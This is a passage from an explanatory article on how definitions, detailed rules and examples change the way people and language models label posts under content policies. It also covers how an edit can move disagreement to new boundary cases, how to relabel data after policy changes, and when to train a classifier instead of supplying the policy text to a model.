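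It is also hard to predict how a definition will change a model's labels. Korre and colleagues ran Llama with four more definitions, one from a research paper and three based on the laws of Israel, Syria and Jordan. The research definition covers any communication that disparages people for any of a long list of characteristics, whereas the Syrian one lists only race. The research definition scored 0.32 and the Syrian one 0.74, although one would expect the broader definition to catch more. The counts of overlapping labels suggest that Llama flagged only about 55 posts under the research definition, which is surely fewer than a person would have flagged if told to look for anything disparaging.

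### Revising codebooks after comparing labels

Unlike those studies, *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* revised definitions in response to disagreements, as a policy team would. It covered 27 labelling tasks from published social science. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones, looked for patterns in the mistakes, and revised each codebook at most once. GPT-4 then relabelled the same cases using the final codebook.

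Accuracy and F1 rose in most tasks, but usually only a little. Precision also rose in most tasks, while recall fell more often than it rose. The revised codebooks mostly made GPT-4 flag fewer cases, which removed false alarms but also lost some correct labels. This would be expected if the edits mainly listed things that don't count. Even with the final codebooks, recall was higher than precision in 20 of the 27 tasks, so false alarms were probably the mistakes the researchers noticed most.

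The improvement on new cases may be smaller still, because the researchers measured it on the cases they had used for the revisions. In their later paper on the same tasks, Pangakis and Wolken write that strategies such as revising the instructions and changing the temperature improved performance "only marginally". In nine of the 27 tasks, when tested on separate cases, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the cases it should have found or got most of its positive labels wrong. Its F1 scores for two concepts from the same collection of political speeches were 0.26 and 0.81.

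GPT-4 had particular trouble with tasks that depended on cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart, or on the context of a conversation. A definition can help with cultural knowledge if it explains where the categories divide, but it can't help with conversational context. GPT-4 did no better on tasks where the researchers had the original instructions word for word than on those where they reconstructed them from the published article. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed in other ways, but it doesn't suggest that exact wording made much difference.

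The method can achieve more than it does in a single round of revision. The experts in the tutoring study achieved much more by labelling disputed remarks and giving reasons. The social science researchers were working with other people's concepts and data, so they could see that GPT-4 and the original labellers disagreed, but not necessarily why the labellers had decided as they did.

### Adding a moderation policy in layers

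The most relevant recent test uses a real moderation policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of Bluesky's policy and compared the results on ModerationBench, their collection of 4,000 posts. The policy came in three parts:

- **Label descriptions** (242 words) define each kind of violation in about a sentence.
- **The rationale** (1,574 words) is Bluesky's community guidelines, with principles such as "Safety First" and a list of protected kinds of expression.
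- **Detailed rules** (1,198 words) state what falls under each label and what doesn't. They explain, for example, that swearing at a situation isn't rude unless it attacks someone.

Every model received the label descriptions, either alone or with the rationale, the detailed rules, or both. On random posts, the detailed rules raised F1 for all the models, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. The rationale helped some models, especially the Qwen ones, but had less effect overall, though it was longer than the rules. The experiments with people left the question of length open, but for models, at least, whether the added text settles particular cases seems to matter more than how long it is.

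The detailed rules made models flag less often, as the revised codebooks did for GPT-4. A label description alone doesn't specify how far "rude" extends, and these models applied the term too broadly. The rules changed few decisions, though. Gemma 4 gave 95% of random posts the same verdict under all four versions of the policy, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. Because fewer than 30 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, removing about two dozen false alarms noticeably improved F1.

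Majumdar and colleagues also found that most pairs of models agreed more on random posts when they had the detailed rules. They measured this with Gwet's AC1, which can rise just because models flag fewer posts. Suppose two models label 100 posts, first with short descriptions and then with detailed rules:

| | Short descriptions | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the post | 15 | 8 |
| Only one flags it | 30 | 24 |
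| Neither flags it | 55 | 68 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

At first each model flags 30 posts, and the other model also flags half of them. Later each flags 20, and the other also flags only 40% of them. The models now agree less on which posts violate the policy, yet AC1 has risen sharply. Kappa or the raw counts would have helped show whether the same thing happened with Bluesky's posts.

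It is also unclear what the F1 scores measure, because the researchers labelled the posts themselves and acknowledge that no expert moderators took part. The detailed rules weren't quite Bluesky's own either, since Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators use. Instead, the team had Claude Sonnet write policy points from the documentation of Hive, the company whose software screens Bluesky's images, and used Bluesky's transparency report for labels that people apply.

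Before labelling, the researchers agreed on their own rules for hard cases such as figurative threats and political criticism. The detailed rules given to the models cover both subjects, so the models may have improved partly because the added text resembled the researchers' own rules. This doesn't undermine the result, since a policy ought to contain the rules used by the people who apply it. But the scores measure how closely the models matched these researchers, and only indirectly how closely they matched Bluesky.

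Not every model can use a longer policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when it used its own list and 0.24 when it used Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. A team that refines its policy with a model like Llama Guard 4 might conclude that its definitions are poor when the model isn't responding to them.

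### Written rules or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also tried to convey the policy through precedents, giving models the short label descriptions, ten posts that Bluesky had already moderated under each label, and ten safe posts. The best F1 scores were close to those with written rules, but the models made different mistakes. These scores are for random posts and use the most typical examples of each label, which worked better than randomly chosen examples.

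| | Precision: rules | Precision: examples | Recall: rules | Recall: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Switching Gemma from rules to examples would catch about six more violations per 1,000 posts but add about 27 false alarms. A platform might accept that trade-off for threats of violence but not for rudeness. Gemini did almost equally well with rules or examples.

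Choosing examples that resembled the post under review made the results worse. Averaged over ten models, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7%, and many of the additional errors were harmless posts labelled as rude. The likely reason is that only the violating examples closely resembled the post. The safe ones came from organisations such as news outlets and universities, which rarely post anything close to rude. A model given ten rude posts similar to the one under review, and no similar post that Bluesky had allowed, would be more likely to flag it.

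The examples also carried over Bluesky's mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues judged about a sixth of the already moderated posts in their benchmark to be safe, and the examples came from the same moderation process. Written rules don't copy individual errors, though they can contain their own. To save space, the researchers left the detailed rules out of the prompts with examples, so they didn't test the combination of written criteria and short examples that OpenAI recommends.

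### What each study measured

| Study and change | Did labels change? | Did labellers agree more? | Did labels come closer to a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: short definition | Yes for bans, unclear for hate speech | No (people) | Not tested |
| Röttger and colleagues: short definition | Little sign of it | No (people) | Not tested |
| Röttger and colleagues: detailed guidelines | Yes | Yes, greatly (people) | Not tested |
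| Halterman and Keith: parts of a codebook removed | Yes | Not tested | Usually further away |
| Korre and colleagues: fuller definition | Yes | Not tested | Depended on the model |
| *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*: one revision | Yes | Not tested | Slightly, on the cases used for the revision |
| Majumdar and colleagues: detailed rules | Yes, on a few posts in a hundred | Mostly (models), by a measure that favours rare flags | Yes |

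The studies of people measured whether they agreed with each other, while the studies of models mostly measured whether their labels matched human ones. The strongest evidence that detailed text raises agreement is the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but the 20 people could have shared a misreading of the guidelines instead of applying them as intended. For models, the evidence supports smaller gains, and it favours text that settles specific cases. In Kim and colleagues' work on disease names, for example, the full guidelines helped far more than later refinements.

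The last column isn't the same as the policy owner's intent, either. The reference labels came from researchers, their assistants, crowdworkers or hired experts, who each read the instructions in their own way. The Gab posts show that a model can come close to matching such labels by following a different rule.

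## Whether disagreement moves to new boundaries

An edit can raise agreement on existing cases and still cause new disputes. The rewritten clause on dangerous activities settled five posts, but labellers must now decide what counts as an "ordinary mistake" and how much is "enough detail to follow". According to the displacement hypothesis, editing a definition generally moves disagreement instead of removing it, because the edit settles the cases its writers had in mind but adds terms with boundary cases of their own.

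The important question is how much of the gain this cancels. Suppose a model and the experts disagree on 30 cases, and an edit ends the original dispute in 22 of them. The other eight remain disputed for the same reason as before. The outcome then depends on how many disagreements turn on the new terms:

| | About the old wording | About the new terms | Total after the edit | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
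| Full displacement | 8 | 22 | 30 | 100% |
| Partial displacement | 8 | 13 | 21 | 59% |
| Net reduction without displacement | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

The displacement rate is the number of disagreements about the new terms divided by the number of old disputes the edit ended (22 here). At 100%, the edit brings no net gain.

In the earlier held-out example, 12 disagreements persisted and nine new ones appeared. The middle row could describe that example if all nine new disagreements and four of the persistent ones are about the new terms. For example, the model and the experts might disagree about a post on jumping off a pier because of the word "dangerous" before the edit and because of "ordinary mistake" afterwards. Comparing only the labels would miss that change, so labellers need to record which words decided each case.

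Editing a policy can still reduce total disagreement even if some of it moves to new boundaries. If every round cut disagreements by 30%, 30 would become 21, then about 15, then about 10. Later rounds would probably achieve less, because the easiest disputes tend to be resolved first.

Counting vague words doesn't let a team estimate how much disagreement will move to new boundaries. A clause that replaces one vague term with three has more boundaries, but agreement will still rise if few posts fall near them.

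### Why some cases stay unclear

The classic argument that no edit can end all disagreement comes from legal philosophy. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it isn't clear whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how any rule, however smoothly it works in ordinary cases, will be uncertain in others.

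Lawmakers can add rules of interpretation, which work much like definitions in a content policy. Hart wrote that these rules "cannot eliminate, though they can diminish" the uncertainty, because they contain general terms that also need interpreting. If the park's rules define a vehicle as "a machine for transporting people", someone still has to decide whether roller skates are a machine. Examples also leave uncertainty, since a boy who watches his father take off his hat in church has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses.

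Hart also blamed limited foresight. People who write rules haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The people who wrote the park rule chose peace and quiet over cars and buses, but they never weighed peace and quiet against a child's electric toy car. When one turns up, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, and that decision makes the rule's aim more definite. The owner of a policy on dangerous activities is in the same position whenever a new stunt becomes popular.

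In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert quotes the philosopher Friedrich Waismann making a similar point about concepts in general, that people limit them only "in some directions". For example, a definition of gold may distinguish it from alloys without settling what to call radioactive gold.

These arguments establish that some unclear cases will remain, but not how many. Hart thought that rules work well most of the time. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the legal realists, and that he thought many of them exaggerated how uncertain the law is because they had studied so many difficult appeals. Hart distinguished a rule's "core" of clear cases from its "penumbra" of doubtful ones.

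He also thought the amount of uncertainty varies by subject. A rule against killing needs only a few exceptions, because people rarely think anything outweighs a life. But nobody can list in advance everything that "reasonable care" requires. If the same holds for content policies, refining a clause on death threats should move less disagreement to new boundaries than refining one on dangerous activities.

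A team can nearly eliminate the penumbra of unclear cases with a rigid test, such as a ban on posts with more than two links. Hart warned that rigid rules settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what those cases will be. Under this ban, labellers would all remove the librarian's long reading list. The edit would bring the displacement rate close to zero, but only by making labellers agree on bad decisions.

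New disputes can also arise over words that seem clear. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked how Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would apply to a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to put there on a pedestal. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule excludes it without considering the rule's purpose. Similarly, "I dare you to climb the crane without a rope" is an example of a violation in the clause on dangerous activities, but labellers might still disagree about a film review that quotes the line.

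### Following one edit through a set of guidelines

In their study of biomedical guidelines, Kim and colleagues tracked types of error from round to round, which gives an unusually close view of what an edit changes. They used three collections of abstracts in which experts had marked disease names. In two, the experts had also marked other things, such as chemicals. All three collections came with detailed guidelines written for people.

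Models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families followed these guidelines and then revised them in a loop:

1. The model marks ten abstracts under the current guidelines.
2. The researchers' software compares its marks with the experts' and groups the discrepancies by the category each side chose. It selects the largest group.
3. The model compares discrepancies from that group with names it marked correctly, and explains what separates them.
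4. It turns the explanation into one general rule of the form IF, THEN, EXCEPT. The exception is there to stop the model from applying the rule too widely.
5. It inserts the rule into the guidelines, under instructions not to make any change that would reverse a correct mark.
6. It marks the ten abstracts again under the new text, and the loop repeats until the score is high enough or stops improving.

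The score was F1, which combines precision (here, the share of the model's marks that match an expert's) and recall (the share of the experts' marks that the model finds). With the original guidelines, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.68 on the disease collection, for an F1 of 0.73. A mark counted as correct only if it covered exactly the same words as an expert's mark and had the same category, so "severe anaemia" was wrong if the expert had marked only "anaemia".

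In its first round on that collection, GPT-5's most common error was missing a "disease class", the guidelines' term for a family of diseases rather than a specific one. It made this error seven times, often in lists of a patient's conditions. GPT-5 responded by writing roughly this rule: IF a condition appears in a list of clinical features, THEN mark each item as a disease class, EXCEPT when the item only describes another noun, such as a gene, or is a general term or a process.

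This rule cut the seven misses to one and also fixed five other errors, in which GPT-5 had labelled a specific disease as a modifier of another noun. Alongside these 11 corrections, it introduced one new error, in which GPT-5 marked "copper accumulation" as a disease class.

The copper error looks like disagreement moving to a new boundary. The rule applies to clinical conditions but not to processes, and copper accumulation could be either. However, GPT-5 may have misread the rule, which is about lists of conditions, while the list in that sentence names the organs where the copper collects.

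The effect on the 100 test abstracts from each collection was smaller. The table shows F1 with a bare prompt, the original guidelines, and the refined guidelines.

| Collection | Model | Bare prompt | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
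| | Gemini | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | Gemini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The original guidelines raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27 over the bare prompt. Refinement added 0.03 or less in eight of the nine combinations.

All nine changes were gains, which counts against full displacement. If the new rules had caused as many errors as they fixed, about half of the changes should have been losses. The probability of nine gains would then be 1 in 512 if the results were independent. But all three models marked the same abstracts, so the results weren't independent, and only four of the gains were statistically significant. The evidence is therefore weaker than that probability suggests.

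Refinement also seems to have helped on new abstracts, despite false positives like the copper one. In the NCBI Disease collection, it raised Gemini's recall from 0.57 to 0.61 and its precision from 0.69 to 0.72. GPT-5 improved on both measures too. Only DeepSeek showed a trade-off, with recall up by 0.02 and precision down by 0.01.

Partial displacement is harder to rule out. After refinement, GPT-5 correctly marked 565 of the 791 names in that collection, roughly 27 more than before. It could have corrected 30 names and made three new errors, or corrected 80 and made 53 new errors. The score would be the same, but in the second case the new errors would have offset most of the corrections.

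### When people change their criteria

Experts can also cause new disagreements by changing their minds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's output. The model had to extract the names of things such as companies from tweets. Participants graded its outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for tests that matched their grades.

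Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

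Participants also interpreted one criterion differently. They all wanted outputs without hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the hashtag character, so it suited only the second participant. The first could state the criterion more precisely only after grading several outputs. As in Hart's toy car example, people hadn't decided what they wanted in a case they hadn't yet seen.

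Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle completely, and compare the situation to a court that keeps receiving new kinds of cases. Their study is too small and short to establish this. Participants graded for at most ten minutes, only three returned to revise their criteria, and none had a written policy to apply. A policy team that has argued about a clause for months may well have steadier views.

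Drift still makes displacement harder to measure because the two can look alike. Suppose that after an edit, the experts decide a post naming every handhold on a climbing route should come down. The model still allows it, so a case on which both sides used to agree becomes a disagreement. The new phrase "enough detail to follow" may have caused the change, or the experts may have become stricter for some other reason. To find out, the team can ask some experts to relabel the cases under the old text while others use the new text. If both groups change their labels equally often, the edit probably isn't responsible.

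Stable labels don't prove that views are stable. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because it seemed bad. This is another reason to hide earlier labels when people relabel cases.

### Disagreement that remains after refinement

Researchers can also look for displacement by examining what people still disagree about after guidelines are refined. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven labelling tasks, ranging from sorting payment records to judging whether an image matches a search. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 examples per task and raised questions about unclear categories. The researchers answered them and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of the 1,500 examples in every task.

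Considerable disagreement remained. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 90% of examples in the image search task, but on only 45% in a task that involved classifying texts from the website Zhihu. The Zhihu task had the longest guidelines and the image search task the shortest. Difficult tasks tend to need more explanation, so this doesn't show that long guidelines cause disagreement.

One payment record came from a business called Leisure Tea House, which fitted the definitions of two categories. Three annotators labelled it "Food & Dining", which covers beverages. The other two chose "Culture & Leisure", which covers leisure venues such as cinemas, bars and card rooms.

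Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreements come mostly from boundary cases, not from systematic ambiguity in the guidelines. Their main evidence is that the five annotators all chose different labels on only about 1% of examples. But people usually split between two labels when a rule is ambiguous, as they did over the tea house, so a low rate of complete disagreement doesn't show that the rules were clear. Five different answers were also impossible on three of the tasks, which had only two or three labels.

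The tea house dispute may come from an ordinary fault in the guidelines, an overlap between two categories, rather than from an earlier edit. The guidelines already treat bars as leisure venues although bars sell drinks, and another sentence could do the same for tea houses.

Even if every remaining disagreement concerned a boundary case, this wouldn't be evidence that disagreement had moved to new boundaries. Clear cases are the easiest to settle, so boundary cases will make up a larger share of what is left. Suppose labellers disagree on 60 cases before an edit, including 30 boundary cases, and on 20 cases afterwards, including 18 boundary cases. Boundary cases have risen from 50% to 90% of the disagreements, but there are 12 fewer of them. Schauer describes a similar selection effect in law, where the cases that reach court are a skewed sample of all disputes.

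Ke and colleagues' work also contains some evidence that disagreement doesn't move entirely to new boundaries. They built a group of models that rewrites its own instructions after mistakes. For payment records, it started with a rule to classify merchants by any industry keyword in their name. A later version sent a record to "Other" if the name was "too generic" and the description was ambiguous. Both conditions create new boundaries, yet the system's labels matched at least two of the five annotators on 92.6% of test records, compared with 84.6% for the same arrangement of models without the rewriting process. The improved system could also look up earlier examples, so the new rules may explain only part of the gain.

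### What a net score can reveal

Most studies report only total agreement before and after an edit. From these totals, readers can calculate only an upper limit on the displacement rate. The rate is highest if the edit resolved every old disagreement and every disagreement after the edit is about the new terms. In that case, it equals the number of disagreements after the edit divided by the number before. In the invented example, this limit is 21/30, or 70%, and the true rate is 59%.

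The limit is informative only when disagreement falls sharply. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, pairs of people disagreed 27.5% of the time with a short definition and 6.3% with detailed guidelines, so new disagreements could have offset at most 23% (6.3/27.5) of those the guidelines resolved. In Kim and colleagues' NCBI Disease collection, GPT-5 missed about 253 names under the original guidelines and 226 under the refined ones, so new misses could have offset up to 89% of those the refinement fixed.

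The hate speech result is the strongest evidence against full displacement of disagreement between people. But it comes from one experiment, and the posts came from an older collection, so perhaps few of them fell near the boundaries in the detailed guidelines. The evidence for displacement is mostly anecdotal, and includes the copper error and a small loss of accuracy on some tutoring labels after edits to others. Partial displacement seems more likely than full displacement, but none of these studies measured its size for content policies.

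Ordinary test sets will tend to underestimate how much disagreement moves to new boundaries. A random sample may contain no posts about cycling without a helmet, so nobody finds out whether labellers agree on what counts as an "ordinary mistake" in such posts. If the expert labels are fixed in advance, the experts also have no chance to disagree about a new term. After a platform publishes a rule, spammers and others will write posts that only just comply with it, so boundary cases that were rare become common.

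### An experiment with fresh cases

A direct test would use cases written around each new term and compare how people and models label them under the old and new texts:

1. Researchers choose about 20 edits from several content policies. Some edits depend on features that labellers can check, such as the number of links, and others require judgement.
2. For each new term, writers who won't label anything produce 40 posts close to the line it draws. For "ordinary mistake", they might vary whether a cyclist wears a helmet and how busy the road is. A few extra posts test clear words in unusual settings, as Fuller's truck does.
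3. The researchers add a random sample of real posts that fall under the old or new clause.
4. They randomly assign moderators to the old or new text. The model labels every post under both texts, with repeated runs to measure chance variation.
5. Everyone, including the model, records the words in the clause that decided each label.

Labellers need to apply both the old and new texts to the same fresh posts to show whether the edit created a dispute. For example, if posts about cycling without a helmet divide labellers equally often under both texts, the dispute predates the new term, but if the posts divide them only under the new text, the edit caused it.

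With two new terms per edit, the writers would produce 1,600 posts, not counting the unusual ones. If three moderators per text spent a minute on each post, the labelling would take 160 hours, which would be feasible for a large platform. The results for a single term would still be rough. If moderators and the model disagreed on 14 of its 40 posts, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate would run from 22% to 50%.

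Written cases can't show how often a boundary matters in practice, so the researchers also need the random sample. They could use it to estimate how many real posts turn on each term and multiply that number by the rate of disagreement. The result for the clause on dangerous activities might look like this, per 10,000 posts about risky activities:

| Source of disagreement | Posts near the line | Rate of disagreement | Disagreements |
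|---|---|---|---|
| Old text: "encourage" and "dangerous" | 800 | 40% | 320 |
| New text: old disputes that remain | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| New text: "ordinary mistake" | 300 | 35% | 105 |
| New text: "enough detail to follow" | 100 | 45% | 45 |

Here the edit ended 280 old disagreements, and 150 disagreements concern its new terms, so the displacement rate is 150/280, or 54%. Total disagreement still falls from 320 to 190. The estimate assumes that people disagree about invented posts near a boundary as often as they do about real ones. The researchers can check this wherever the random sample includes enough real posts about the same term.

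The team could also use the figures to choose its next edit. "Enough detail to follow" has the higher rate of disagreement, but "ordinary mistake" causes more than twice as many disputes, so the team should clarify that term first. If further definitions only produced new disputes at the same rate, it would make more sense to send those posts to a specialist than to add another sentence to the policy.

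## Relabelling data and training on the revised policy

Editing the policy makes some existing labels wrong. For example, the rewritten clause on dangerous activities allows the celebrity's video praising a climb without a rope. If the video is still labelled "violating", a team that tests or trains a model on that label is using a rule the platform has dropped.

The number of labels that change depends on the edit. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Moderators had sorted 50,000 posts by how strongly the posts set men and women against each other. Four new exemptions, including one for posts about personal heartbreak and one for legal information, then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The researchers designed this change as a test of moderation systems, so a typical edit may affect far fewer posts.

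### Finding the labels that changed

Experts can relabel an entire golden set of a few hundred cases, but training data can run to hundreds of thousands, so the team has to search for the affected cases. If labellers recorded the clause behind each decision, the team can find every case decided under the edited clause. But this misses cases that the clause didn't previously cover, such as hateful posts about refugees that labellers had filed under harassment. Lu and colleagues instead search by content, using example posts to find similar ones and keywords for the people or subjects the rule concerns. Moderators then check the results.

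A more thorough method uses a model to compare the two texts on every case:

1. The model labels each stored case under the old text and again under the new one.
2. Where the two labels differ, the model repeats both several times. The team drops any case whose most common label is the same under both texts.
3. Experts relabel the remaining cases under the new text, without seeing the model's labels.
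4. All other cases keep their existing labels, and experts check a random sample of them.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used a similar comparison to avoid relabelling their whole dataset after every major policy change. In an invented example of the saving, there are 100,000 stored posts, each model label costs $0.002, and an expert earning $40 an hour takes a minute per post.

| Step | Amount of work | Cost |
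|---|---|---|
| Model labels every post under both texts | 200,000 labels | $400 |
| Model repeats the 7,000 posts that changed, four more times per text | 56,000 labels | $112 |
| Experts relabel the 5,000 posts that still differ | 83 hours | $3,333 |
| Experts check 1,000 of the other 95,000 posts | 17 hours | $667 |
| **Total** | | **$4,512** |
| Experts relabel everything instead | 1,667 hours | $66,667 |

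If the edit changed one label in five, as the Xiaohongshu exemptions did, the method would cost roughly $15,000, still less than a quarter of the full price.

The method misses an outdated label if the model makes the same mistake under both versions of the policy. For example, a model that flags every quoted slur, whatever the exception allows, will give the same label before and after the exception changes. Experts can use the random sample to estimate how many outdated labels remain. If they find five in the 1,000 posts they check, about 475 remain among the 95,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 200 to 1,100. Checking extra posts related to the edited clause would find more of them.

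A team that has lost the old policy text can compare the model's labels under the new text directly with the stored ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of this kind on publicly available safety datasets. Its system looked for content that violated current policies but had a safe label, and the researchers reversed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. They report reversal rates of 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. Some of the reversed labels may have been wrong from the start. Because the system checked only safe labels, the audit would also have missed labels that were too strict.

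### Recording the policy version

Each label needs a tag for the policy version it follows. When a label changes, the team should add a new record and keep the old one, because a user may appeal a removal that was correct under the rules at the time.

| Post | Version | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity praises a climb without a rope | 1 | Violating | Expert decision |
| Celebrity praises a climb without a rope | 2 | Allowed | Expert decision |
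| Dare to jump off a pier at low tide | 1 | Violating | Expert decision |
| Dare to jump off a pier at low tide | 2 | Violating | Carried over, no change in model label |

The last column separates labels that an expert has confirmed under the new text from labels that the team only assumes are still right. If the model turns out to have misread the new clause, the team can recheck the carried-over labels.

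Changes to the model's prompt need a record too, even when the rules stay the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) propose a "prompt genealogy" that lists each change in wording or format with the reason for it. They acknowledge that documenting every small change is a lot of work. A reasonable compromise is to save every version automatically and require a written reason only when labels on the golden set change.

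### Supplying the policy as text or training a classifier

A platform can give the revised policy to a language model to read before each decision. Or it can use the policy to label data and train a smaller classifier on those labels, which was an optional last step in OpenAI's original workflow.

| | Policy supplied as text | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | Higher, since the model processes the policy every time | Low |
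| Speed | Slower, especially if the model writes a rationale | Fast |
| Next edit | Takes effect once the team has tested the new text | Waits for relabelling, training and testing |
| Reasons | The model can cite a clause | Usually only a score |

A small classifier can be accurate enough. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter classifier that averaged an F1 of 0.829 on public safety tests. Two larger models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored 0.821 and 0.825. All three had learned fixed rules in training, so the result doesn't show how a classifier compares with a model that reads a policy.

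Na estimates that the classifier needs about 100 times less computation than the larger model. That estimate assumes the larger model rereads its whole input for each token it generates. In practice, software stores and reuses the results of most of that work, so the saving is probably much smaller.

For a large platform, even a tenfold saving would justify training a classifier. If an edit costs $5,000 in relabelling and retraining, and reading the policy costs $0.002 per post, a classifier at a tenth of the price would save $1,800 a day on a million posts and recover the cost of the edit in about three days. At 1,000 posts a day, recovering that cost would take more than seven years.

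A large platform can combine the two by giving the new text to a language model straight away and using that model for posts the edited clause might affect until the new classifier is ready. Using a model to label the training data also shortens the wait. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image classifier trained on data that Google's Gemini 2 Flash labelled using detailed policies and a few examples, and says this allows rapid policy adaptation. But if the labelling model misreads a clause, the classifier will be trained on the resulting errors.

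### How OpenAI builds its moderation data

OpenAI's free moderation classifier, omni-moderation, uses the second approach. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI builds the training data in a continuous loop that combines real data stripped of identifying details, expert annotation, targeted synthetic data and active learning, which uses the current model to choose which cases people label next. For details, the document refers to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the classifier.

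In that version, the current model scored a large random sample of real traffic. The team then chose some cases at random, some that the model scored as likely to violate a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. About 40% of the cases chosen this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

Annotators labelled the cases, and the team met regularly to review those on which annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. It used these meetings to add examples and clearer definitions to the instructions, so it was already using disagreements between people to refine its policy. The team also added synthetic examples where the model was weak. For instance, an early model rated "black women." as hateful, so the team built sentences that paired insults with either demographic groups or objects such as a black blanket.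 However, adding a large amount of synthetic data with unchecked labels made the model worse.

To find wrong labels, Markov and colleagues also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They audited a sample of the examples where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the examples with disagreements.

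This check works for scattered mistakes but can fail after a policy edit. Suppose the training data contain 900 posts labelled under an old rule and 100 similar ones labelled under the new rule. Both models will probably learn the old rule and flag the 100 correct labels as suspicious. Version tags prevent this by showing the team which rule each label follows.

### What outdated labels do to a classifier

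Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions led to inconsistent labels, which made it harder for the model to learn. More recent work suggests that classifiers can tolerate a good deal of random labelling error. Na's classifier stayed accurate even when a large share of its training labels had been randomly corrupted.

Outdated labels differ from random labelling errors because they are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 training posts quote a slur to condemn it, and a new exception allows all of them. If a random 10% have the wrong label, the classifier still learns from the other 900 to allow such posts. But if the team relabels only 200 and leaves 800 as violations, the classifier will probably learn the old rule. Those 800 labels would make up only 0.8% of a training set of 100,000 posts, so the problem would be easy to miss in the overall error rate.

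The Xiaohongshu study offers some direct evidence. It tested six systems before and after the exemptions. The table shows three of them: a language model that received the policy as text, the same model fine-tuned on labelled posts, and CaseLaw, which labels a post by a vote among the most similar past cases. The figures are averages across four levels of risk:

| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
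|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as text | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model after the change. If they didn't, its loss of 11 to 12 points is partly due to outdated labels. Outdated labels can't account for the whole loss, since the model that read the policy had no training labels to go out of date and still lost about four points. The exemptions were probably harder to apply than the original rules.

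The fine-tuned model remained about 19 points ahead of the one that read the policy. A platform should therefore test both before assuming that a model given the new policy text will beat an outdated classifier. CaseLaw, which doesn't need retraining, held up best, but only after the researchers had relabelled its stored cases.

Mixing datasets labelled under different policies causes similar problems. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with an added "controversial" label that users can treat as either safe or unsafe. On most test datasets, the better of these two settings beat the version without the label, which the report attributes to inconsistent policies across datasets. But picking the better setting for each dataset after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain. A cleaner test of the effect of outdated labels would train one classifier on the old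 labels and another on the corrected ones, then score both under the new policy.

### Retesting when the model changes

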